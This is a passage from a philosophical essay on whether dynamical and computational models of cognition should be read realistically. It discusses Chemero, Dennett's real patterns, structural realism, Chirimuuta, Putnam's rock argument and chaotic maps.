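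Bridgeman's other example was the nerve cell. Thousands of graded signals spread across the cell's membrane, fade with distance and time, and add together. If the total passes a threshold, the cell sends out a pulse whose size carries no information, although its timing may. One can describe this process with differential equations, or reduce the cell to a simple switch, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts did in 1943, and describe networks of such switches with the logic of true and false. Bridgeman calls the choice between these descriptions largely pragmatic.

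Bridgeman's objection is much more general than Beer's. If van Gelder repaired his definitions so that every system was clearly either dynamical or computational, Beer's objection would no longer apply, but Bridgeman's still would. Bridgeman rejects the realist reading of both kinds of model. Both are useful for some purposes, but both leave out most of what happens in a brain, and he sees no reason to take the success of either as revealing what the brain literally is.

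Van Gelder replied with his appeal to common sense about the solar system, and said that Bridgeman had given no argument strong enough to overturn it. He added that a realist can accept both a dynamical and a computational description of the brain. He is right about this, because the equations and the description of the nerve cell as a switch capture different features, and the cell may have both.

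The appeal to common sense mostly restates realism. Realism about the planets was not always common sense either. Andreas Osiander's preface to Copernicus's 1543 book advised readers to treat the moving Earth as an aid to calculation that need not be true. Astronomers later came to believe that the Earth moves because other kinds of evidence accumulated, including telescope observations. Eliasmith pointed out that there is no such independent evidence for the valences in Decision Field Theory.

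Bridgeman's position has a weakness that van Gelder didn't press. Bridgeman describes the graded signals in the membrane and remarks that if this is not a dynamical system, it is difficult to imagine what is. He also reports the spreading, the fading and the threshold as plain facts. He is apparently a realist about the parts of the cell and an instrumentalist about the mathematics, and he doesn't say why he draws the line there. He might answer that physiologists can record a membrane's voltage with an electrode, whereas nobody can record a preference. That would be reasonable, but it would make him an instrumentalist only about models whose variables nobody can measure independently, and relative phase can be measured independently.

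### Chemero's dynamical stance

The philosopher Anthony Chemero used the word "stance" more precisely in a related dispute. Most cognitive scientists explain behaviour by representations, internal states that stand for things in the world. Anti-representationalists want to explain it without them, and many hope to do so with dynamical models. Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, split their view into two theses, closely matching van Gelder's distinction between nature and knowledge. The ontological thesis is that cognitive systems contain no representations. The epistemological thesis is that the best theories of cognition need not mention any. Chemero gives reason to think the ontological thesis is false, but allows that the epistemological one may be true.

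His test case is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines, which van Gelder had held up in 1995 as a model of control without computation. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine down again. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine, then

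d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where n is a gearing constant, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction at the hinges. The first term pushes the arms out, the second pulls them down and the third damps their swing. When the arms are at rest away from the vertical, the first two terms cancel, so that cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle that turns 50 times a minute holds them at about 44 degrees, and one that turns 70 times a minute at about 69. Each steady speed above a minimum has its own angle.

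Chemero concludes that the angle of a steam governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He adapts a definition from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, which *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a psychologist's notes on Chemero's book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, sets out in three parts. A representation stands between something that produces it and something that uses it. Its function is to fit the user's behaviour to some aspect of the environment, even when that aspect is absent. Other states of the same kind correspond to other states of the environment. The arms stand between the spindle and the valve, they serve to fit the valve to the engine's speed, and different angles go with different speeds. If a steam governor has representations, it seems hopeless to claim that minds have none.

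This defeats the ontological thesis easily. According to *Chemero (2009), Chapter 4* (2011), which continues the same notes, the definition is so broad that it starts to lose its explanatory value. Beer finds a similar problem with "dynamical" and "computational", but he infers that there is no fact of the matter, whereas Chemero accepts that there is one and denies that it helps anybody. To say what the angle represents, one must already know how the governor works, and one learns that from the equations. Describing the angle as a representation afterwards does not improve any prediction.

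Chemero calls working without the gloss "the dynamical stance", after the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts an agent's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The dynamical stance is worth taking only if many dynamical models work without the gloss and the best explanations of cognition are among them. To support the first condition, Chemero cites robots from the University of Sussex whose control networks evolved by simulated selection. The researchers described one robot as a small recurrent network coupled to an environment with two variables, the robot's distance from the centre of the space and the angle it would have to turn to face the centre. The network and environment together form a system with a point attractor at the target. One can predict the robot's tracking behaviour from this account without asking which network units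 represent what.

Chemero's dynamical stance suspends the use of representations, but a researcher who adopts it can still believe that the arm angle and the engine speed really do depend on each other as the equations describe. So despite its name, the stance is not instrumentalism about dynamics. Chemero doesn't offer the argument an instrumentalist about dynamical models needs, which is one against a realist reading of those variables.

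A commenter on the notes, Neuroskeptic, raised a good objection. If a scanner is connected to a printer, someone could write equations that predict the copy from the original, including the loss of resolution, without mentioning the image file that passes between them. The equations would be accurate but wouldn't explain how copying works. Other readers replied that the stance fails Chemero's second condition here, because a better explanation is available. That explanation is presumably better because the file exists and deleting it before printing would prevent the copy. So deciding when the stance is worth taking may require finding out what is inside the system, which is the question the stance was meant to postpone.

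### Atoms and the next experiment

Chemero thought the epistemological thesis faced a potentially serious difficulty, which he illustrates with a dispute from physics. Around 1900, Ernst Mach maintained that physicists should describe how observable phenomena depend on one another and should not believe in atoms, which nobody could observe. Ludwig Boltzmann defended atoms as necessary to physics. Mach lost, and according to Chemero he deserved to, because atomic theory, unlike Mach's approach, continually gave physicists ideas for new experiments.

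Chemero worries that dynamical cognitive science is in the same position as Mach. Researchers find a pattern of behaviour and then fit a model to it, but they can't use the model to work out what to look for next. They can with a theory of representation, since anyone who posits a stored mental image can ask how large it is or how fast a person can rotate it. If this worry is justified, psychologists would do better to act as if there were representations, whether or not there are any, and even the modest epistemological thesis would be bad advice.

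The comparison gives realists limited help, because a theory's power to suggest experiments is a reason to use it, and an instrumentalist can use it too. The case for believing in atoms became much stronger with a new kind of evidence, when Jean Perrin's measurements, from 1908 on, agreed with Albert Einstein's 1905 calculation of how far a visible grain in water should wander if molecules were striking it. Chemero's difficulty is about fruitfulness, so it threatens his stance but gives no one a reason to believe in representations.

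In the 2009 book, Chemero offers two answers. The first is that dynamical models can guide discovery by themselves, as in Haken, Kelso and Bunz's model of finger movement. The second is that researchers can take their guiding theory from elsewhere, so the dynamical stance does not have to supply its own hypotheses. He proposes the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who held that animals perceive their surroundings directly, without building an inner picture of them.

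Chemero defends the first answer further in a later chapter, *Dynamics, Data, and Noise in the Cognitive Sciences*, where he lists extensions of the finger model to attention, learning, handedness, speech, sentence processing and coordination between people. He also explains that the guidance came from physics. Kelso and his colleagues Peter Kugler and Michael Turvey imported the mathematics, and its assumptions about how ordered patterns form and break down suggested what to measure next. Nothing in Gibson's theory called for such a model, and Gibson's 1979 book contains no equations. Chemero needs results like the slowing of recovery before the switch, which the model predicted before experimenters looked for it.

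*Chemero (2009), Chapter 4* calls the finger model an odd choice, partly because most of the discoveries it led to suggest that it is wrong. Fuchs and Kelso read the record more favourably. But if the complaint is correct, it helps Chemero's argument, since a model that leads researchers to its own errors has guided discovery. An instrumentalist could also cite the model as one that was fruitful without being true. A realist could reply that it was fruitful because it got the gradual loss of stability right, even if its exact equation is wrong.

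### One agent, two analyses

In the same later chapter, Chemero recommends pluralism about explanation. He borrows a comparison with the Mississippi River, whose sediment and place in American literature have different explanations. Those explanations cover different topics, but pluralism challenges realists more when two accounts cover the same behaviour of the same thing, as in a case Beer and Paul Williams built in 2015.

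Beer and Williams worked with simulated agents. Beer describes the task in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*. Two objects of different sizes fall towards the agent one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The agent therefore has to retain something about the first object, the cue, until the second, the probe, arrives. A small recurrent network controls the agent, and coupled differential equations give the rate at which each neuron's state changes. Beer and Williams used an evolutionary algorithm to find a solution instead of designing one themselves. The algorithm adjusted the network's parameters over many generations, keeping the agents that performed best. They then analysed how a successful agent did the task.

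One analysis used information theory. The mutual information between a neuron's state and the cue's size is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the size. Suppose cues come in four equally likely sizes, so identifying one takes two yes-or-no questions, or two bits. If the neuron has a different state for each size, it carries two bits about the cue. If it has one state for the two small sizes and another for the two large ones, it carries one bit, and if its state is always the same, it carries none. Beer and Williams calculated such quantities from moment to moment, which let them follow information about the cue from neuron to neuron, find where the network held it when the probe appeared, and see when information about the *relative* size of the two objects emerged.

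The other analysis was dynamical. Because the agent's sensory input keeps changing as the probe falls, Beer and Williams used what they call a quasistatic approximation. They froze the input at each moment and worked out where the network would then settle. Early in the probe's fall there is one attractor, and the network moves towards it on every trial. Later a bifurcation leaves two attractors, one associated with catching and one with avoiding, and the paths separate into two bundles.

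The two accounts are consistent, since one neuron carries the most information about relative size when the two bundles are farthest apart. But neither account is a simplified version of the other. Each trial has its own path, but mutual information is defined only across many trials, because it depends on how the neuron's state varies with the size of the cue.

Beer describes the two theories as "distinct mathematical lenses" and says that the concern should not be which approach is right. The results don't require instrumentalism, although these remarks suggest it. Given the set of cues, whether a neuron carries one bit about their size at a certain moment is a matter of fact. The experimenter chooses the cues, and a different set would give a different figure, just as a car's speed depends on what one measures it against. The attractors look more like artefacts, because the network never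 reaches them while the input is changing. But they too correspond to something one can check, by holding the input still and watching where the network settles. The case rules out the idea that only one of two good accounts can be true, but realists can give up that idea without becoming instrumentalists.

The case does not settle the dispute of 1998 either. Mutual information is defined for any two quantities that vary together, with or without symbols and algorithms, so an agent that carries information need not be a digital computer in van Gelder's sense. An earlier experiment by Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) comes closer to settling the dispute. They evolved an agent with three neurons that had to learn which of two smells signalled edible food, and to relearn it whenever the signals were reversed. They recorded the network's state just after each smell and each reward or punishment,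 and found that the states fell into a few clusters. They then treated each cluster as a single state and obtained a finite-state machine, a list of discrete states with rules for moving between them. The same network thus has both a quantitative description and a computational one, much as Beer's commentary would lead one to expect.

Even so, the three researchers caution that the finite-state machine only summarises the network's normal operation and is not equivalent to its dynamics. They also gave the network an input it had never received during its evolution, a smell that appears and doesn't go away. The differential equations determine how the network responds, but the finite-state machine has no rule for this input. An experimenter who tested the agent only on its usual task would have had much less reason to prefer either description.

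## Middle positions: real patterns, structures and perspectives

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer's finite-state machine description of their agent left out much of what the network did, but it correctly described how the agent normally behaved. Someone who believes only complete and exact descriptions would have to reject it, while an instrumentalist would use it as a convenient summary without believing anything further. Several philosophers find both reactions too extreme. They think a simplified description can get something right about the world, but they disagree about what that is.

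### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett thought that such descriptions correctly identify patterns. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs are real in a mild sense, much as centres of gravity are. Two critics had already attacked this comparison, one arguing that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions and the other that they are obviously real.

Dennett explains what makes a pattern real using a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If every row runs ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, a sender can give that rule in a few dozen bits and add a list of exceptions if the printer got some dots wrong. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

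We can calculate how much error it takes to destroy a pattern. If the printer flips 1% of the dots at random, an efficient code needs about 73 bits to specify which ones. It needs about 422 bits at 10% and about 730 at 25%, so stating the rule and its exceptions still takes fewer bits than the 900 needed to list every dot. At 50%, the exceptions alone take all 900 bits, so there is no longer a pattern.

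Dennett's best-known example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off or stays off. Nothing in this rule is about movement, but some shapes seem to travel. The simplest is the glider, which has five cells on in a three-by-three square: the middle cell of the top row, the right-hand cell of the middle row and all three cells of the bottom row. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

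After 40 steps, then, the glider will be ten cells down and ten to the right. Working this out from Conway's rule would mean applying it about a thousand times, because 25 cells could change at each step (the glider's square and the ring of cells around it). The shortcut carries a small risk of error, since a stray live cell in the glider's path can destroy the glider. It saves more work for larger patterns. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and other shapes. An observer who recognised it as one could predict its next move by looking for a good chess move, instead of updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times.

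The same test applies to an attractor. Suppose experimenters knock someone's fingers away from antiphase a hundred times and take fifty readings of the relative phase after each knock, at eight bits per reading. The raw record takes 40,000 bits. If they used the finger equation, they would need to record only its parameters, the hundred starting phases and a correction for jitter in each reading. If each correction takes three bits, the total is about 16,000 bits, so the convergence on antiphase is a real pattern in these data.

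But if nobody disturbs the fingers, "φ stays near π, with some jitter" describes the record just as briefly, and it doesn't imply that φ would return after a disturbance. Compression therefore supports belief in an attractor only when the data include some recoveries from disturbances. Dennett would probably accept this, because he holds that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means finding a causal power, which experimenters can test by changing something and observing the result.

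A real pattern also need not be an attractor. If one deletes the single cell in the glider's top row, the other four turn within three steps into a ring of six cells that then stays fixed. By contrast, a small disturbance to antiphase dies away as long as antiphase is stable.

We can infer little from a real pattern about what produces it. Dennett makes a second set of striped pictures by scattering black dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly picking three neighbouring dots and recolouring them to match the majority. This produces fairly sharp stripes, although the process has no rule about stripes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett thinks this requirement is too strict, since very many small events can add up to an orderly pattern without any orderly process behind it. On his view, an attractor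 can be real whatever mechanism produces it.

### Are patterns too cheap?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this admits every pattern. He treats any series as a pattern if adding a remainder to it gives the data. The series 3, 5, 4, 6 is 3, 3, 3, 3 plus a remainder of 0, 2, 1, 3. It is also 9, 0, 9, 0 plus a remainder of −6, 5, −5, 6, and it can be split in endlessly many other ways.

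Scientists find several patterns in one set of data. Measurements of sea level show a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, caused by the Earth's rotation. Uneven gravity produces broad hills and valleys, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, winds and differences in density produce smaller variations, such as a 20-centimetre difference between the two ends of the Panama Canal. An oceanographer studying the bulge treats the rest as noise. McAllister sees no principled reason to count only some of these patterns as real, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. In his view, every component of the data must have some cause in the world, because the world produced the whole.

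That last step doesn't follow. The world produced 3, 5, 4, 6, but whoever did the arithmetic added the nines in the second split and then had to subtract them in the remainder. The split doesn't shorten the description either. Dennett's test is quite demanding, since under any given code, fewer than one in 500 possible 900-dot pictures has a description at least ten bits shorter than the full list.

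McAllister has a better argument against using brevity to identify real causes. How well a pattern compresses the data depends partly on the noise around it. Changing the other causes could therefore make a bogus pattern compress the data better than one with a real cause, even though the real cause was still operating. This suggests that a single data set is not enough to show that a pattern has a real cause, and that researchers should check whether the pattern persists when conditions change.

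Dennett's test is also too generous to descriptions with useless parts. A description that saves 400 bits would still pass with a useless 20-bit clause added, because it would still be shorter than the list. James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened the test in 2007 with a definition that McAllister quotes. They require a real pattern to support predictions beyond the data at hand, and they exclude it if a more economical pattern would support the same predictions. McAllister objects that only one pattern per set of data could then be real, and that they give no reason to expect this. His objection seems weaker than it sounds, because the most economical description of sea level would presumably include the bulge, the gravity and the tides as parts.

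Millhouse (2021) proposes another criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can interpret it that way. This helps answer the critics who told van Gelder that any object instantiates any system. A few lines of code can turn recordings of two fingers into relative phase, but a program that read the same values off the molecules of a wall would probably need a table with a separate entry for every moment.

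In *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview with the University of Arizona College of Information Science, Millhouse presents real patterns as an answer to people who conclude that all models are useful fictions because they contain idealisations. The answer works fairly well, since a description can contain errors and still be much shorter than the data.

### Structural realism

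Structural realists think that a good model gets relations right. The philosopher John Worrall revived the view in 1989, partly in response to the fact that successful theories have often posited things that later scientists rejected. In the 1820s, for example, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations. Worrall thinks we should believe in the relations that such equations express, but not in the things that scientists posit to explain them. Ladyman and Ross go further and hold that structures are real but individual entities are not.

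In a dynamical model, the structure is the way each variable's rate of change depends on the current state. It includes what follows from this dependence: how many attractors there are, which starting points lead to which attractor, and how attractors appear or vanish as a parameter changes. For the fingers, it includes the loss of the antiphase attractor at a critical speed, but not what fingers are or how the nervous system links them. If two limbs have slightly different natural frequencies, the attractors shift but the overall arrangement stays the same. (Which features survive a change of variables is a further question.)

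Structural realism is most useful for models whose variables nobody can measure. Van Gelder concedes that sometimes only the attractors match anything in the agent, which is a structural realist position, though he doesn't call it that. Someone could likewise doubt that the valences in Decision Field Theory exist and still believe that something in a decision-maker builds up until it reaches a threshold.

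The mathematician Max Newman raised the main objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell: claims about structure alone have too little content to be worth believing. Suppose a model has four states, in which the first leads to the second, the second and third both lead to the fourth, and the fourth leads to itself. If the claim is only that some four things stand in some relation of this form, four coins in a drawer make it true, because one can number the coins and call the list of pairs 1–2, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–4 a relation. The claim then amounts to little more than that at least four things exist.

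Ladyman and Ross can reply that they mean modal relations, which concern what can, must or would happen. The coins don't meet this requirement because nothing about the first coin brings about the second. Dynamical models suit this reply well because their rules also cover states a system has never been in, and experimenters can push the system into such a state to test whether the rules hold.

But this reply requires a structural realist to say which quantities stand in the relations and how to change them, since otherwise no one could test what would happen. Anyone can measure relative phase, so in that case structural realism differs little from ordinary realism. The two still differ about valences, but there it also remains harder to say what the structural realist believes.

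### Chirimuuta and the sense of touch

Perspectivists hold that scientific knowledge always comes from some historical and practical point of view. The philosopher Ronald Giere meant this as a middle way between realism and the idea that theories are mere social conventions. Michela Massimi's version stays close to realism, because she accepts facts that are independent of any perspective and takes scientific statements literally. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Brain Abstracted*, departs further from realism. She calls her view haptic realism, because she thinks scientific knowledge is more like touch than sight. Someone deciding where to cut a melon taps it and turns it over, and what they learn depends on how they handle the melon and what they want it for.

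Chirimuuta begins with the brain's complexity. A human brain has about 85 billion nerve cells, and a single synapse, the junction between two of them, contains 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein. No usable model could include all this, so neuroscientists simplify in ways that suit their aims. Researchers who want to treat memory loss will describe the hippocampus, a region important for memory, differently from researchers who want to build artificial agents. Chirimuuta denies that either group describes the hippocampus as it is in itself.

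Her most detailed example is the "simple cell" in the visual cortex, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in cats in 1962. A simple cell responds to a bar of light at a particular place and angle. In the standard model, the cell adds up the light in one elongated region and subtracts the light in the regions alongside.

Chirimuuta argues that the experiments helped create this tidy behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetised the animals, which removed the effects of movement and attention. They used spots and bars of light, which produce simpler responses in the cells than natural scenes do. Physiologists of the period moved the electrode until they found cells that responded strongly, and averaged the results over many trials. Later researchers sorted the cells by a ratio that turns a continuous spread into two separate groups. Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2006 that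 the standard model accounts for only 15% of the behaviour of neurons in this area.

Chirimuuta concludes that the simple cell is an "ideal pattern", the joint product of the scientists and the brain. Cells in the laboratory really do respond in roughly this way, so the simple cell is not a fiction, but one should not assume that it exists in a cat going about its life. Dennett thinks an observer's interests determine which already existing pattern the observer picks out, whereas Chirimuuta thinks scientists' simplifications help create the pattern.

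She also denies that practical success shows a model to be true. The simplified model of the visual cortex inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 network, an ancestor of the networks that now recognise faces and text. But signals in that model flow in only one direction, whereas the real visual cortex also receives a lot of feedback from the rest of the brain.

This argument seems to apply less to the finger model than to the simple cell. Although experimenters set the pace and ignore everything but two rhythms, the same two patterns appear between different limbs and between different people, so a single procedure is unlikely to have created them. The argument applies more to neural manifolds, the low-dimensional surfaces researchers find in recordings of many neurons, because finding them takes much more processing.

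Critics worry that perspectivism slides into instrumentalism. Chirimuuta replies that scientific models can represent parts of nature, that they go beyond summarising data, and that the brain limits which models work. She also rejects the label "middle position". She says that realists and instrumentalists both picture science at its best as passively absorbing facts, and disagree only about which facts. In her blog post *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she argues that the worry that simplified models must all be false comes from the realist's demand for accurate representation.

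The point about limits doesn't separate her from instrumentalists, who can agree that the world determines which tools work, so the difference must come from her claim that models represent. She weakens that claim by holding that nobody can separate the scientist's contribution from the brain's, and by reading computational models as analogies rather than literal descriptions. Massimi much more clearly keeps the idea that models are true or false.

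In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Haueis (2026) reports a further realist answer from Zoe Drayson, who argues that interaction with the brain may explain how scientists acquire knowledge without counting against a realist reading of it. This seems right about individual cells, since it can be a fact that a certain cell, in an anaesthetised cat looking at bars of light, adds and subtracts light as the model describes. Chirimuuta's case is stronger for the categories, because the sharp border between simple and complex cells comes partly from the analysis. According to Haueis, Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues also object that Chirimuuta cannot speak of scientists interacting with brains and stay neutral about whether those interactions are independent of anyone's mind.

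### When two models fit equally well

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the conflict between rival interpretations. Suppose two people use different accounts of Ella's beliefs to predict what she will do. One expects her to order steak and the other lobster, and each treats their own wrong predictions as noise. If both predict equally well over the years, and neither can use the other's successes to improve, Dennett holds that both patterns are real and that there need be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. A realist who takes both accounts literally cannot accept this, because at least one must be wrong where they contradict each other.

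| Position | Conclusion when two models fit equally well |
|---|---|
| Realism | Where the models conflict, at most one is true. Further evidence may show which. |
| Instrumentalism | Use whichever is more convenient. The fit is no reason to believe in what either one posits. |
| Dennett's real patterns | Both patterns can be real, even if the models disagree about particular cases. |
| Structural realism | Believe in the relations that both models share, and suspend judgement about the rest. |
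| Chirimuuta's haptic realism | Each may suit a different purpose. Neither describes the brain as it is apart from all inquiry. |

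## Whether a system fixes which dynamical description of it is true

Dennett's two accounts of Ella are hard to find, since most guesses about what a person believes would predict her behaviour badly. Some philosophers have argued that descriptions of a system's inner states are much easier to find. They say that if one can freely choose which physical states count as which states of the description, almost any description fits almost any system. The nature claim, that people instantiate a dynamical system of a certain kind, would then be empty, because the same would be true of a rock and almost any rival description would also be true of people.

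### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. He was arguing against a theory he had once championed, that having a mind means running the right program.

The philosopher Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument for a finite-state automaton (another name for a finite-state machine) that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes, from 12:00 to 12:07, the rock has to go through the sequence ABABABA. Putnam gets it to do so in five steps:

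1. Divide the period into seven one-minute stages. Let s1 be the set of all the complete physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on.
2. Observe that no complete state occurs twice. Gravity and radiation from natural clocks reach every ordinary object, so its exact condition keeps changing, and the seven sets do not overlap.
3. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".
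4. Read off the sequence, which is ABABABA.
5. Argue that each state causes the next, because the rock's condition and the influences at its surface together determine what it does.

The second step matters because a physical state that occurred in both the first and second minutes would count as A and B at the same time. The argument works for any automaton, so the same rock also implements every other one. As *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* points out, a brain would then implement infinitely many automata at once. If implementing the right one is enough for having a mind, each brain would have a great many minds.

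In their 1998 commentaries, Ronald Chrisley and Gregory Mulhauser used this argument against van Gelder. Chrisley wrote that Putnam's tricks would show that every physical system instantiates every dynamical system. Mulhauser added that any finite series of measurements fits infinitely many mathematical descriptions. Van Gelder had said only that higher-level variables are "somehow constructed" out of lower-level ones, and Mulhauser thought this allowed wildly contrived constructions.

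Neither gave an example, but a rock warming in the sun can serve as one. Suppose its temperature, measured once a minute, is 20.0, 20.3, 20.7 and then 21.2 degrees, and let these temperatures stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1. Under this mapping, the rock follows the rule "halve the number every minute", a dynamical system with an attractor at zero. We could equally match the rock's condition at each instant to the relative phase that the finger equation gives for that instant, and the rock would appear to relax towards antiphase.

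### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that an automaton's rule covers more than what happens on one run. It specifies which state would follow each state, however the system reached it. The rock does not satisfy such a rule. If a cloud had passed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that is neither A nor B. Putnam's fifth step avoids this only by taking the influences of the following minute as given. His construction also matches nothing in the rock to any automaton states that do not occur on the run.

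The warm rock fails in the same way. If someone cools it from 20.7 degrees back to 20.3, nothing ensures that it will be at 20.7 a minute later. The matching gives no number for 20.5 degrees.

In *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, Chrisley makes a related objection to Putnam's idea of a cause, which comes from mathematical physics and which Putnam admits is weaker than the everyday one. Chrisley imagines a man, Smith, whose face twitches whenever he drops a stone on a glass. Anyone who knew the laws and the surrounding conditions could predict from the twitch that the glass would break, but the twitch doesn't break it. Chrisley also describes a computer screen showing an animated Turing machine. The pictures match the machine's states one for one, but the screen only depicts the machine, because no picture causes the next. An experimenter could confirm this by altering one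 picture and seeing that the next was unchanged.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending the weaker result that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. Chalmers had already conceded this. Whether a trace is enough depends on what one wants to show. It is not enough to show that a system has an attractor, because that also depends on how the system would respond to disturbances that may never happen. Putnam's argument is therefore harder for van Fraassen's constructive empiricists to answer than for realists, because constructive empiricists cannot appeal to what would have happened to explain what is wrong with Putnam's claim about the rock.

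Demanding the right response to disturbances does not solve the whole problem, because Chalmers shows that a fairly ordinary object can meet this demand if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays where one sets it. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, which alternate with each other. The clock's successive readings count as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Whichever state one puts the object into, the right state follows. The same method works for every automaton that takes no input.

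It works for equations too. A diver's watch has a minute hand that advances steadily and a bezel, a ring that stays where it is set. Let t be the number of minutes the hand shows and j the number on the bezel, and define x as j divided by 2 to the power t. With the bezel at 8, x is 8, 4, 2 and 1 at zero, one, two and three minutes. Moving the hand or turning the bezel gives x a new value, which still halves every minute. Now define φ as the phase that the finger equation gives after t minutes from a starting phase of j. The watch then satisfies the finger equation, and continues to do so however one disturbs the hand or the bezel.

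In 1998 Chrisley thought that computation could escape this difficulty but dynamical systems could not, because the solution relied on discrete states. But the solution in the earlier paper relies on real causes and on connections to inputs and outputs, which a quantity can have as well as a symbol can. Chalmers goes further by using automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. Dynamicists can use this requirement too. In a model with three neurons, one can disturb a single neuron's value and leave the other two momentarily unchanged, whereas moving the watch's hand would alter all three values at once. The requirement doesn't help with the finger equation, which has only one variable.

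Van Gelder replied briefly that universal realizability is a general problem in metaphysics, not one about the dynamical hypothesis, and that every inquiry has to treat some problems as provisionally solved. In practice, scientists judge which correspondences are reasonable. They hold that the planets obey Newton's laws and not the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for nerve impulses, even if someone could contrive a correspondence between the planets and those equations. This is a fair account of scientific practice, but a realist also needs to explain what makes the scientists' judgement right.

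His own hypothesis suggests a better reply. It requires both that an agent instantiate a quantitative system and that the agent's performances be behaviours of that system. The watch's φ doesn't move any fingers, so it isn't an alternative to the φ that experimenters measure. It seems harmless to admit that a watch has a feature that halves every minute, since nothing the watch does depends on it. On this reading, a description of a person has to begin with what actually happens to the person and end with what the person actually does, so only the states in between can be contrived.

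### Distances that come from the behaviour

Van Gelder defines a system as dynamical if its behaviour depends systematically on distances between its states, so anyone free to choose the distances can perhaps make any system dynamical. Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn tried this with the Turing machine, van Gelder's standard example of a non-dynamical system. They defined the distance between two of its states as the smallest number of steps between them. The machine's behaviour then depends on distance in a very simple way, because every step takes it to a state one unit away.

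Van Gelder doubted that this measure is always a metric, and he was right. In a machine that goes from A to B to C and then stops, B can be reached from A in one step, but A can't be reached from B at all, and a metric must give the same distance in both directions. Counting steps regardless of direction does give a metric for this machine, with A and B one unit apart, B and C one apart, and A and C two apart. Chater and Hahn may have had this in mind, since they remark that a neighbouring state need not be accessible, just as dynamical systems can't run backwards in time.

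Van Gelder's other reply is much stronger. Nobody can know Chater and Hahn's distances without first knowing how the machine behaves. "The machine always moves by one unit" is therefore true of every machine, because the moves define the units. By contrast, an experimenter can measure relative phase in degrees without knowing how it changes, and might have found that large deviations from antiphase shrink no faster than small ones. Van Gelder therefore amended his definition to require a metric that one can specify independently of the system's behaviour.

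The amendment allows researchers to choose their variables after seeing the data. Kelso picked relative phase out of many measurable quantities because it captured the switch, but the values of relative phase do not depend on the finger equation. Decision Field Theory is a harder case, because researchers must infer its valences largely from the choices that the valences are meant to explain. Van Gelder's demand therefore seems to count against one of his own examples, at least until someone finds another way to measure valence. The demand also fails to exclude the diver's watch, since anyone could write down the formula for x without having seen a watch run.

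### One cycle in two equations

Two natural descriptions of the same behaviour can give different distances between states. The tent map takes a number y between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is at most one half, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. Starting at 0.4, it gives 0.8 and then 0.4 again. The logistic map, used in simple models of animal populations, replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Starting at 0.345, it gives 0.905 and then 0.345 again, allowing for rounding.

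The logistic map and the tent map are translations of each other through the formula x = sin²(πy/2). If θ is the angle πy/2 in radians, then x = sin²θ, and the logistic rule 4x(1 − x) gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). The logistic map therefore doubles the angle. The tent map does the same when y is at most one half, because it doubles y. Above one half, it gives 2 − 2y instead of 2y, but the squared sine is the same for both. Each y corresponds to exactly one x, and if the two maps start at corresponding values, their values correspond at every later step.

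A description can also use letters instead of numbers, with L for any state below one half and R for any state above it. The cycle becomes LRLRLR in both maps, and a step of either map amounts to deleting the first letter.

| Feature | Tent map | Logistic map |
|---|---|---|
| States that do not change | 0 and 0.667 | 0 and 0.75 |
| The two-step cycle | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.345, 0.905 |
| The cycle in letters | LRLR… | LRLR… |
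| Entropy | 1 bit per step | 1 bit per step |
| Growth of a tiny gap over one round of the cycle | 4 times | 4 times |
| Growth of a tiny gap at state 0, per step | 2 times | 4 times |
| Gap between y = 0 and y = 0.1, or their partners | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| Gap between y = 0.46 and y = 0.54, or their partners | 0.08 | 0.125 |
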